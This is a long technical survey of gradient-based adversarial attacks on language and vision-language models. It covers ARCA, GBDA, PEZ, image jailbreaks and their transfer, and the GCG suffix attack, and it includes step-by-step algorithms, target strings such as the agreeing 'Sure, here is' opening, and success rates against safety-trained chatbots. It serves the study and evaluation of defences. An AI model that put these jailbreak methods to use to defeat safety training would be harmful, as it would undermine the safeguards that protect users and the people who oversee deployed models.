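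ARCA was tested on GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. One task was to find a prompt that makes the model write exactly a given toxic phrase of one to three tokens, without using any of the phrase's words in the prompt. For three-token phrases on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and GBDA, a method that optimizes blends of tokens, 4%. These rates exclude phrases for which no method ever found a prompt. With those phrases included, all three methods failed more often than they succeeded. Because the output was fixed, ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt on this task came entirely from averaging the gradients.

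Another task was to find, for each of the 100 US senators, a prompt that GPT-2 would complete with that senator's name. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. Some of the prompts exposed factual errors. For instance, after two words that called for a senator from Oklahoma, GPT-2 produced the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

The exact term mattered when the search could change the output too. ARCA reliably found non-toxic prompts with toxic completions, and it found some French and German prompts that GPT-2 continued in English. AutoPrompt found no prompts of either kind. For the toxicity task, the researchers had to score words one by one, because searching against a neural toxicity classifier turned up non-toxic text that the classifier labeled toxic.

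Jones and colleagues also tested whether prompts transferred to a much larger model, OpenAI's davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. They took 100 three-token prompts that each made GPT-2 write a two-token toxic phrase. Davinci-002 wrote the identical phrase for 4% of them and the same first token for 50%, and 21% of its outputs were toxic. The 21% figure is hard to interpret because many of the prompts that ARCA found on GPT-2 were themselves insulting or profane, which might draw a toxic reply from any model, and the study reports no rate for comparable prompts written without optimization.

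### Before chatbots

All these searches pick a position before they choose a token. If no swap at that position helps, the step's forward passes are wasted, even when a good swap exists elsewhere in the string. Zou and colleagues later drew candidates from all positions at once.

The models were also small, and none had been trained to refuse requests. On GPT-J, the largest, ARCA's success rate on the senators was 58%, lower than on GPT-2.

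ARCA optimized the tokens immediately before the output, which was another advantage that an attacker on a chatbot would lack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that a chat application inserts its own markers between the user's message and the reply, so the user never controls the last tokens the model reads. In their tests on Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time.

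## GBDA and PEZ: optimizing blended or rounded tokens

ARCA and its predecessors use the gradient only to pick candidate tokens for one position, then check them with forward passes. An image attack changes every pixel at every step and needs no such check. GBDA (2021) and PEZ (2023) were attempts to apply this kind of gradient descent to text. GBDA optimizes blends of tokens and samples real text from them afterwards. PEZ optimizes continuous embeddings but rounds them to real tokens whenever it computes a gradient.

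### Blends and the relaxation gap

A one-hot vector puts a weight of 1 on a single token. If the weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, the position holds a blend of tokens, and its embedding is the same blend of their embeddings:

e(p) = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

Here p_v is the weight of token v. Gradient descent can now adjust the weights by small amounts, a technique known as continuous relaxation. The model can process a blend, but a text prompt can't contain one, so the attacker has to turn each blend back into a token at the end.

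Suppose the toy vocabulary has only tokens a and c, with embeddings 0 and 3. The loss (e − 1)² is 1 for a and 4 for c. A blend of two thirds a and one third c has the embedding 1, where the loss is 0. Rounding to the token with the larger weight returns a, with a loss of 1. The relaxation gap, the increase in loss when real tokens replace a blend, is therefore 1. Optimizing the blend further cannot reduce the gap, because the blend's loss is already at its minimum. Drawing a token at random according to the weights gives a two thirds of the time and c one third of the time, for a higher average loss of 2.

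He and Glass ran into this gap in 2018, when none of the inputs that succeeded in their relaxed search still worked after rounding. In 2026, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* still described the final conversion to tokens as the bottleneck of such methods.

*JANUS* (2026), an attack on image generators, bounds the error from rounding by the distance from the optimized embedding to the nearest real token, times a constant that limits how steeply the objective can change. Staying close to real tokens should therefore help, but only if the model behaves similarly at nearby embeddings. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, found that it may not. They trained soft prompts, which are freely optimized embeddings, both to make GPT-2 perform a classification task and to round to a text unrelated to the task. On AG's News, the second requirement lowered average accuracy only from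 88.1% to 87.3%, and the rounded prompts matched the unrelated texts almost word for word. So an embedding can round to a text without having that text's effect on the model, a mismatch that was greater in larger models.

### GBDA: learning a distribution over texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which looks for a probability distribution whose samples usually fool a classifier. GBDA keeps a table with one row for each position and one column for each token. A softmax turns each row into probabilities by exponentiating its entries and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

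The attacker wants to lower the average loss of texts sampled from these probabilities, but sampling has no gradient. GBDA replaces it with the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced independently. It starts from an exact way to sample. To each entry θ_v in a row, add a random number g_v = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1, and choose the token with the largest sum. This chooses every token with exactly its softmax probability. Only the choice of the largest sum lacks a useful gradient, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a second softmax:

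p_v = exp((θ_v + g_v)/T) / Σᵤ exp((θᵤ + gᵤ)/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature T determines how close each sample comes to a single token. Suppose the row for the toy assigns probability 2/3 to *a* and 1/3 to *c*, and the random numbers are 0.2 for *a* and 0.5 for *c*.

| Temperature | Weight of a | Weight of c | Blended embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
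| 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.47 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

At a temperature of 1, the loss is close to zero and is a poor guide to the true loss of either token. At 0.1, the sample is almost pure a, and its loss is close to a's true loss of 1. A low temperature therefore narrows the relaxation gap during the search. Jang and colleagues explain that it also makes the gradients noisier, so they start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. *The Concrete Distribution* reports that this was unnecessary in its experiments.

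However, a low temperature doesn't determine which token to use. Geisler and colleagues point out that each sample can be nearly one-hot while the probabilities it is drawn from stay spread out. In the toy example, one sample in three would still be mostly c.

GBDA starts from the original text by setting the entry for each original token to 12 or 15 and all others to zero. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 76% or 98%. The attack then takes 100 gradient steps, each on ten sampled blends, to minimize

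average of [ margin loss + λ_lm · (negative log-probability of the text) + λ_sim · (1 − similarity to the original) ]

The margin loss reaches zero once a wrong label outscores the correct one by a set amount. The second term uses a language model to score how plausible each token is after the ones before it. The third uses BERTScore, which matches each token of the original to the most similar token in the new text by comparing vectors that reflect the surrounding words. Both penalties can be computed on blended tokens, so gradient descent can minimize all three terms together. The language model has to share the classifier's vocabulary, so the researchers trained a new one to attack BERT.

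Without the fluency term, the altered news articles filled up with fragments and nonsense words. With it, they read much more like news.

### What GBDA did to classifiers

After the optimization, Guo and colleagues sampled up to 100 texts made of real tokens from the learned distribution and stopped at the first one the classifier got wrong. They also ran a transfer attack, which needs only the labels BERT outputs. They optimized the attack on GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 samples on BERT. The table gives BERT's accuracy on topic classification (AG's News) and on two sets of reviews.

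| Task | Original text | Attack optimized on BERT | Attack optimized on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% |

On Yelp the transfer attack lowered accuracy more than the direct one, probably because it had ten times as many draws and altered the text more. It also compared well with earlier attacks on the same classifier. On AG's News, BERT-Attack, which gets substitute words from a language model, left BERT with 10.6% accuracy after an average of 213 queries. GBDA needed 107, not counting the gradient steps on GPT-2. A full GBDA attack took about 20 seconds per text, roughly the same as BERT-Attack.

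GBDA handles the remaining gap between blends and tokens by sampling repeatedly from the distribution, so these figures do not show that one sample is usually enough. Repeated sampling works when checking a sample takes one forward pass and any wrong label will do. It would help less when an attacker needs one particular reply and the samples rarely come close.

Some of the successes are also doubtful because the attack may have changed the right answer, a problem that earlier word-swap attacks shared. In one of the paper's examples, the model judges whether a sentence follows from a statement about limits on pesticides in water. The attack changes "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the model switches from "contradiction" to "entailment", as a careful reader might too. Guo and colleagues measured similarity with a sentence-encoding model, which gave most altered texts a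 score above 0.8 but can miss a change like this one.

GBDA can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, and its table needs about 10 million entries for a 200-token text with GPT-2. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) called GBDA the only white-box attack its authors knew of on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

### Why rounding after every step stalls

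An attacker could avoid blends by copying PGD more literally: take a gradient step in embedding space, move to the nearest real token, and repeat. In symbols, with α as the step size,

e ← nearest(e − α∇L(e))

Wallace and colleagues had tried a version of this for their triggers and found it slow. Projection causes trouble for text because the permitted embeddings are isolated points, so it moves the result of nearly every step. If a step is shorter than half the distance to the closest other token, the starting token is still the nearest, and the projection cancels the step completely, so repeating such steps makes no progress. For images, the norm ball is a solid box, and the projection leaves alone any step that ends inside it, so four steps of 2/255 in the same direction add up to 8/255.

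Larger steps can escape but may overshoot. With all three tokens back in the toy, the search starts at a, where the slope is −2:

- With α = 0.1, the step leads to 0.2, and rounding returns a. The search never moves.
- With α = 0.3, it leads to 0.6, which rounds to b, with a loss of 0.
- With α = 1.2, it leads to 2.4, which rounds to c. The next step leads to −1.8 and back to a, and the search alternates between the two forever.

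In a real embedding space, the nearest token can also be far from the optimized embedding. In *EDITOR*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) optimized embeddings for an image generator and found a cosine similarity of only 0.167 between an optimized embedding and its nearest-token version (identical directions would give 1).

Researchers who train neural networks with weights restricted to a few values, to save memory, had met the same problem. *Training Quantized Nets* (Li, De and colleagues, 2017) explains that rounding to the nearest permitted value erases updates much smaller than the gap between values, so a weight may never leave its starting value. The effect also occurs in language models. In *Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding* (2024), a 130-million-parameter model with three permitted weight values failed to converge under this kind of rounding.

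One remedy is BinaryConnect, an older training method that Li and colleagues analysed. It keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, computes the gradient at the rounded weights, and applies that gradient to the copy. Small updates can then accumulate in the copy until they change the rounded weights.

### PEZ: a continuous copy of the prompt

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, applied this idea to prompts. Their algorithm, PEZ, starts with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and repeats two operations:

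e′ = nearest(e)

e ← e − α∇L(e′)

The model's input is always e′, which is real text. The continuous copy e accumulates the gradients across steps, and rounding it at the end gives the prompt.

In the three-token toy example, PEZ with α = 0.1 moves its continuous copy from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, using the slope at token a for each step. At 0.6 the nearest token is b, where the slope is zero, so the search stops. Token b is the best of the three, and the simpler method got stuck before reaching it with the same step size.

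If b is missing, the copy climbs from 0 to 1.6, past the midpoint between a and c. The slope at c then moves it back to 1.2, and it keeps cycling through 1.4, 1.6 and 1.2. The rounded prompt is a for two steps and c for one, the same shares as in the perfect blend. PEZ avoids measuring the loss of a blend, but it can still hover around an embedding that no token has, and the token it returns depends on when it stops. Li and colleagues describe the same risk for weights, where the continuous copy may settle on a boundary at which a tiny change flips the rounded value. An attacker can guard against this by keeping the best prompt found during the run. In the classification experiments, Wen and colleagues checked their prompts on held-out data every 100 steps.

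PEZ also relies on an approximation, since it applies the gradient computed at one point to another point that may be far away.

### Prompts for images and for classification

Wen and colleagues first used PEZ to find a short prompt that would make an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture. They used CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors so that matching pairs point in similar directions. PEZ adjusted eight tokens for 3,000 steps to bring the prompt's vector close to the picture's. They then gave the prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion and used a larger CLIP model to compare the new image with the original. The table shows average similarity for pictures from the web (LAION) and portraits of celebrities (Celeb-A).

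| Method | Tokens | Web pictures | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.602 |
| Gradient step, then rounding | 8 | 0.689 | 0.595 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.583 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.558 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.360 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.451 |

PEZ nearly matched or beat CLIP Interrogator, which combines an automatic caption with phrases from a large collection of keywords, while using about a tenth of the tokens. PEZ's lead over the two methods that round after every step, one of which is FluentPrompt (which also adds noise), is at most 0.02. Keeping a continuous copy therefore made little difference to the final images once the other methods had suitable step sizes. For its language experiments, the paper tried step sizes of 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ and 1 to 10 for the other two, and it reports that the best setting for FluentPrompt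 varied a lot from model to model.

Soft prompts scored far below PEZ on both kinds of picture, even though they were not restricted to real tokens and Stable Diffusion uses the same text encoder as the CLIP model that guided the search. Similarly, lengthening PEZ prompts always lowered the loss on CLIP, but the generated images were best at around 16 tokens. Restricting the search to a few real tokens seems to have kept it from exploiting quirks of CLIP's image encoder that the generator does not share.

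In the paper's one attack, Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find prompts that omitted a word banned by a commercial image service but still produced the picture the ban was meant to block.

For classification, PEZ looked for ten tokens to place before each text so that GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, would label it correctly.

| Method | Film reviews | AG's News | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
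| Gradient step, then rounding | 87.6% | 74.4% | 87.8% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3% | 74.6% | 87.4% |
| PEZ, no fluency term | 88.1% | 77.1% | 87.7% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

PEZ was clearly better than the other token methods only on news, where it was still almost 16 points behind the soft prompt. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, since ten real tokens might not be able to do what ten free embeddings can. The paper calls the first method in the table a version of AutoPrompt, but that method omits AutoPrompt's shortlist and the forward passes that check it, so the results do not show whether PEZ beats the earlier coordinate searches.

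Prompts made of real tokens had a clear advantage when they had to work on another model. A soft prompt for GPT-2 Large can't be used on a model with embeddings of a different size. PEZ's film-review prompts, optimized on GPT-2 Large with a fluency term, raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model almost nine times as large, from 58.7% to 72.4%. Prompts from plain rounding raised it to 65.3%.

None of these experiments tested requests that a model had been trained to refuse. Geisler and colleagues describe the success of GBDA and PEZ on such requests as negligible, though both remain among the baselines in Ben-Tov and Sharif's 2026 library. Relaxation worked better in later methods, including Geisler and colleagues' attack, the embedding search in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), and the method in *GPT, But Backwards*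 (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) for reconstructing prompts from a model's outputs. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) brings back the Gumbel-softmax to speed up the search for suffixes.

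## The 2023 test that text attacks failed and image attacks passed

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three language models. GPT-2 had no chat training, LLaMA had been trained to chat but not to refuse, and Vicuna was a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic and other harmful replies. Each test case paired a harmless conversation with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attack could add 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question, and it succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

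| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Moving the free tokens from before the question to after it raised ARCA's success rate on LLaMA from 2% to 61%, so the search was far weaker when the tokens were farther from the reply. With the tokens before the question, ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna. LLaMA had no safety training, so safety training can't explain ARCA's failure there. Vicuna looked much more robust than LLaMA only when the tokens came after the question.

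Some of the successes were also dubious. In one case, Vicuna swore at the user and then added that it was joking.

### Robust model or weak attack?

The attacks' low success rates on Vicuna could mean either that safety training had left almost no prompts that worked, or that such prompts existed and the searches missed them. More attacks on Vicuna could not show which was true, because nobody knew whether a working prompt existed in a given case. Carlini and his co-authors therefore built cases where they knew one existed.

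The researchers took short texts from Wikipedia that GPT-2 almost always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, the next token is nearly always "Obama". They then placed many different token strings in front of each text and recorded what GPT-2 generated next. When there were too many possible strings to try, they sampled a million at random. A few strings changed the continuation. For example, if the string in front mentions a first name and opens a bracket, GPT-2 may close the bracket after "Barack" instead of generating "Obama".

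The rarest continuation became the target. In symbols, if p is the fixed text and q the target, the attack has to find a string s such that

GPT-2's continuation of (s followed by p) = q

The brute-force search had already found one such s, and the attack could return that one or any other. The researchers set the target's probability at about one in a million, so random guessing would need around a million tries on average. The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the case. The researchers also tried giving the attacks more tokens than the known solution used.

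| Tokens the attack could use | Cases ARCA solved | Cases GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The test included only cases that brute force had solved, so these rates mean that both attacks usually miss solutions that exist. Even with ten times as many tokens, which gave it vastly more strings to choose from, ARCA failed in more than two thirds of the cases. Its failure on Vicuna is therefore poor evidence that Vicuna is robust.

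All the test cases come from GPT-2 because brute force took too much computation to run on larger models. The targets are also harmless. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on a model trained to refuse. But the cases were also harder than the original task. With 30 tokens to work with, ARCA had made GPT-2 produce toxic phrases at least 67% of the time, but it solved 11% of the cases in this test. An attack can evidently fail most of this test and still find many adversarial prompts. The test also could not show whether Vicuna had any adversarial prompts.

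### The same language model with an image input

Carlini and colleagues then attacked vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In the models they attacked, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a trained projector converts these to the size of token embeddings. The language model processes the result alongside the embeddings of the user's words. No step rounds a vector to a real token, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the token-forcing loss with respect to the pixels. Uploading a picture therefore gives the attacker something close to a soft prompt, which can't be entered by typing.

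The attack was ordinary PGD, started from random noise and run for at most 500 steps, with a distortion limit so large that it hardly mattered. The targets came from the same collection of toxic phrases as before. PGD succeeded in every case on all four models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. LLaVA needed the smallest change to the image. Its average ℓ2 distortion (the straight-line distance between the original and altered images) was 0.86, compared with 2.51 to 3.91 for the others. The paper calls LLaVA ten times as vulnerable, but these figures give a factor of three to five.

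MiniGPT-4 allows an especially direct comparison with text attacks because it contains Vicuna with its weights frozen. ARCA had made Vicuna write the chosen phrase in at most 8% of cases, while PGD on an image made MiniGPT-4 do so every time.

An attacker may not need the language model's gradients. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) optimized a harmless-looking picture until CLIP, LLaVA's vision encoder, gave it almost the same embedding as a picture of a forbidden subject. They paired it with a vaguely worded question. LLaVA processes pictures only through this encoder, so it treated the harmless-looking picture as the forbidden one. Matching the embedding of a picture worked much better than matching that of a written description, although CLIP is trained to give pictures and their descriptions similar embeddings.

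Images have a small rounding problem too. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) found that saving an optimized picture with whole-number pixel values could break the attack. To counter this, they added random noise, about as large as the rounding error, at every optimization step. They also looked for one picture per model that would work with any request. When the target was a single fixed opening to the reply, these pictures drew unsafe replies to 21–48% of harmful requests, depending on the model. When the target varied among several agreeing phrases, the range rose to 65–93%.

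### The conjecture

Carlini and colleagues conjectured, based on the known-solution test and the image attacks, that a better text attack might make safety-trained language models produce harmful output. They acknowledged that they couldn't prove it.

Neither result proves that a text prompt could make Vicuna misbehave. The image attacks show that some vectors can, but those vectors need not match the embeddings of any tokens. The known-solution test shows that searches miss working prompts on GPT-2, but it doesn't establish that any exist for Vicuna. The conjecture was still reasonable, and greedy coordinate gradient, a text attack published the following month, confirmed it.

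Carlini and colleagues proposed their test as a minimum standard for later attacks. Their stated aim was to improve the evaluation of defences.

### When images become tokens too

Some newer models turn pictures into discrete tokens, which makes gradient-based attacks on images difficult in the same way as attacks on text. Chameleon, a model from Meta, encodes an image as 1,024 vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that the output stays constant until a vector crosses the boundary between two entries. If the codebook entries are 0, 1 and 3, for example, moving a vector from 0.3 to 0.4 doesn't change the output, so the gradient there is zero. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the token because it crosses the boundary at 0.5.

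In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a small network, which they called a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate the rounding step smoothly. Gradient descent can then adjust the pixels again. They built two versions of the shortcut. One maps each vector straight to an embedding, and the other maps it to a set of weights over the tokens, which gives a blend like those in GBDA.

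With the shortcut in Chameleon, the embedding version produced a successful image for 70.0% of 80 harmful requests and the blend version for 71.3%. With the real tokenizer, these rates fell to 0% and 47.5%, respectively, another example of the relaxation gap. The embedding version probably did worse because nothing kept its output near the embeddings of real tokens.

The blend version also depended on its softmax temperature. The small network had learned its task so well that it put nearly all the weight on one token, which left almost no gradient towards the others. A higher temperature spread the weight out.

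| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the shortcut | 12.9% | 25.6% | 34.7% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| Success with the real tokenizer | 0.0% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

GBDA's low temperatures keep its samples close to real tokens. In this test, the samples started out too close, and the attack worked best at intermediate temperatures.

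Rando and his co-authors conclude that image attacks beat the text attack, greedy coordinate gradient, with well under half the computation. The text attack succeeded on 63.8% of the requests. But the image figures come from a model that still had the shortcut, which no deployed model would have. Against Chameleon as released, the best image result was 47.5%, lower than the text attack's.

A straight-through estimator is a simpler repair that needs no extra network. It rounds as usual on the forward pass and ignores the rounding on the backward pass. PEZ relies on a similar approximation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used this method against classifiers built on two image tokenizers. With UniTok, accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 67.3% to zero at a limit of 2/255. With TiTok, accuracy on an easier set of photographs fell from 93.6% to 2.6% at 2/255 and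 to zero at 4/255.

They also found that an attacker can ignore the tokens and instead push the encoder's vectors, before any rounding, as far as possible from where they started. This second attack often does nearly as well as an attack on the complete classifier. Changing tokens does not guarantee success, since even failed attacks on TiTok changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens.

Making a model write a particular text is harder than making a classifier wrong, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues give examples of this too. With the attack limited to 4/255, a language model that uses UniTok captioned ordinary photographs with sentences they had chosen, including a request to transfer money.

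Converting images to discrete tokens protects them poorly because the attacker still controls the pixels. PEZ has to create a continuous copy of the prompt, which may not round to anything useful. An image is already a continuous input, and small changes to it can push a vector across the boundary between two codes. The image remains a valid input whatever tokens result.

Retraining the tokenizer helps somewhat. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained UniTok's encoder to give altered pictures nearly the same vectors as the originals, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Training with alterations of up to 8/255 raised average accuracy over three datasets from zero to 50.1% under attacks of up to 4/255, but lowered it from 84.1% to 77.8% on unaltered pictures.

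### Why image attacks rarely transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models and found that an image optimized to jailbreak one model had almost no effect on any other, even when the two shared a vision encoder or a language model. Researchers had expected these images to transfer because adversarial images often transfer between classifiers. The optimized image always worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps. Optimizing one image against eight models at once took no more steps than optimizing it against one, but the image still failed on every model outside the group.

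Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only to near-copies of the attacked model. When the target had the same starting weights but some additional training data, its harmfulness score, as rated by another language model, rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. An image made for one model lost most of its effect on later versions of that model as training continued. Attacking eight near-copies together gave strong transfer to a ninth, except when the ninth had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

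They suggest that an image gives the optimizer too much freedom. By their rough count, a 512-by-512 colour image has around 10 to the power of 2 million possible versions, vastly more than a 20-token suffix. Among so many images, the optimizer can easily find one that exploits the quirks of a single model, or of eight models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, found evidence that such images are plentiful. They took two images that successfully attacked the same model and looked for a path between them. On a straight line, 12 of 21 sampled images worked, but on an optimized curve all 21 did.

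The number of possible images can't be the full explanation, since the images that transfer between classifiers also have thousands of free pixel values, though usually under a tight limit. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different one. Suppose that a network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network stores the same information in rotated form. It uses Q⁻¹φ(x) as its internal vector and Qᵀw as its weights, where Q is the rotation. The two rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input transfers perfectly. Now add a vector δ to the internal vector of each network. The outputs change by

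w · δ in the first network, and w · (Qδ) in the second

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, the harm to the second network averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√H of the harm to the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%, and half the time the attack helps the second network instead of harming it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the shared input for vision-language models, while a picture acts more like a change to the internal vectors. Their reason is that each model has learned its own way of feeding pictures to its language model. Consistent with this, soft prompts did not transfer between independently developed language models, but did between versions of one model fine-tuned on different data, whose internal vectors were nearly parallel. Text suffixes optimized on two vision-language models worked on others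 up to 100% of the time, though they failed completely on some. Attacks also transferred when the researchers bypassed the projector and optimized the vectors that the language model receives.

The proof doesn't cover pictures. Pixels are input data just as words are, and if two vision-language models gave the same output for every picture, an image attack on one would work equally well on the other. The argument for treating pictures as internal changes therefore depends on the experiments, which covered only models with a separately trained projector. Rando and colleagues found the same lack of transfer in Chameleon, which has no such projector. Their images had no effect on a larger Chameleon and raised the success rate on a LLaVA model only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while text suffixes raised it to as much as 41.3%.

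Some later attacks have transferred better between models. Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimized an image on three models and increased the share of unsafe replies from a fourth, LLaVA-1.5. But LLaVA-1.5 was an easy target. Before any attack, it gave unsafe replies to 18.5% of requests, compared with 1.9% to 3.4% for the other models.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They optimized one image on one model while randomly rotating, scaling and shifting it. They also penalized differences between neighbouring pixels and rewarded replies with roughly the right meaning instead of one exact wording. On five other open models, the average success rate was 52%, compared with 6% for the plain requests. Part of the gain comes from an instruction that the attack adds to the text of the request. On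 four of these models, the average success rate was 25% with the text alone, 30% with the text and an unconstrained image, and 58% with the text and the full method's image. Constraining the image was therefore essential, as Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected. The successful images contained shapes that looked like letters. On three small commercial models, the attack raised the success rate only from 20% to 32%.

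Zhang and colleagues report larger gains on more recent commercial models. Their images beat FigStep, an earlier attack that writes the request into the picture, by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the method first collects each target model's answers to other jailbreak images and trains two small classifiers on them to predict when the model will refuse and when it will produce harmful text. The gradients of those classifiers then guide the search, so the attack uses information from the model it is supposed to transfer to.

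## Greedy coordinate gradient: the suffix attack of July 2023

Carlini and colleagues had conjectured that a better text attack might break chatbots with safety training. A month later Zou and colleagues, a team that included Carlini, published one. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) appends a suffix, usually of 20 tokens, to a request and changes the suffix one token at a time. It is mostly built from existing parts, scoring swaps with a gradient, as HotFlip does, and checking a shortlist with forward passes, as AutoPrompt does. Zou and colleagues attribute the attack's success to how it combines these parts with a suitable target text.

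### Choosing the target

GCG minimizes the token-forcing loss, so the attacker has to fix a target in advance. The target is "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because most requests have many possible answers, the attacker's wording may be very improbable for the model, and the target would fit only one request. People writing jailbreaks by hand had already told chatbots to begin with "Sure", with modest success. GCG instead searches for tokens that make the opening probable.

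The restatement keeps the reply on the subject. Attacks through images had often succeeded by forcing only the first token of the reply, but a text suffix can make "Sure" more probable by instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke, which is useless to the attacker.

Even the longer target can fail. Geisler and colleagues show a case where GCG raised the probability of the agreeing opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1, a small Google model, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. To measure how often the fixed target causes the attack to fail, they kept GCG's search settings and replaced the target with sampled replies that a second model scored for harm. The table gives attack success rates on 200 requests.

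| Model | Agreeing opening | Scored replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

On Llama 3, the failure rate fell from 65% to 27%, so a large part of GCG's failures there came from its target text. Against the circuit-breaker defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 50%, but this gain is less clear-cut because the 50% covers only requests for which the attack had already worked on the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful replies it had found there. On the full set of requests, without those replies as a starting point, the success rate was 23%.

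### One step of the search

The suffix starts as a row of exclamation marks. Each step then does the following:

1. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient of the loss at the one-hot vector of every suffix position.
2. For each position, the attack shortlists the k tokens whose gradient entries are most negative. These are the tokens that the straight-line estimate expects to lower the loss most.
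3. It draws B swaps at random. For each one, it picks a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all B altered suffixes to get their exact losses.
5. The suffix with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

HotFlip's score subtracts the current token's gradient entry, but GCG, like AutoPrompt, leaves it out. This doesn't affect GCG's shortlists, because each position has its own and the search never compares estimates across positions. It would distort a single ranking of all possible swaps, since the entry differs between positions.

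GCG accepts the best of the B swaps even when all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

Zou and colleagues used 20 positions, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. The shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step checks a tenth of them. A full run makes 500 × 512 = 256,000 exact checks and computes 500 gradients. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later plain-language account by Zou, Wang and colleagues, gives the vocabulary of models like Llama as about 32,000 tokens, so 20 positions allow about 640,000 single-token swaps. Checking each once would take more than twice as many forward passes as a full GCG run.

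The attack still takes far more computation than image attacks do. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, count 513,000 model evaluations for a run against two models at once, which matches 500 steps with 512 checks and one gradient computation per model at each step. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, since one to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image classifier.

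### The change from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt picks one position per step and tests candidate tokens only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions, about 26 per position. The GCG paper calls this a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect.

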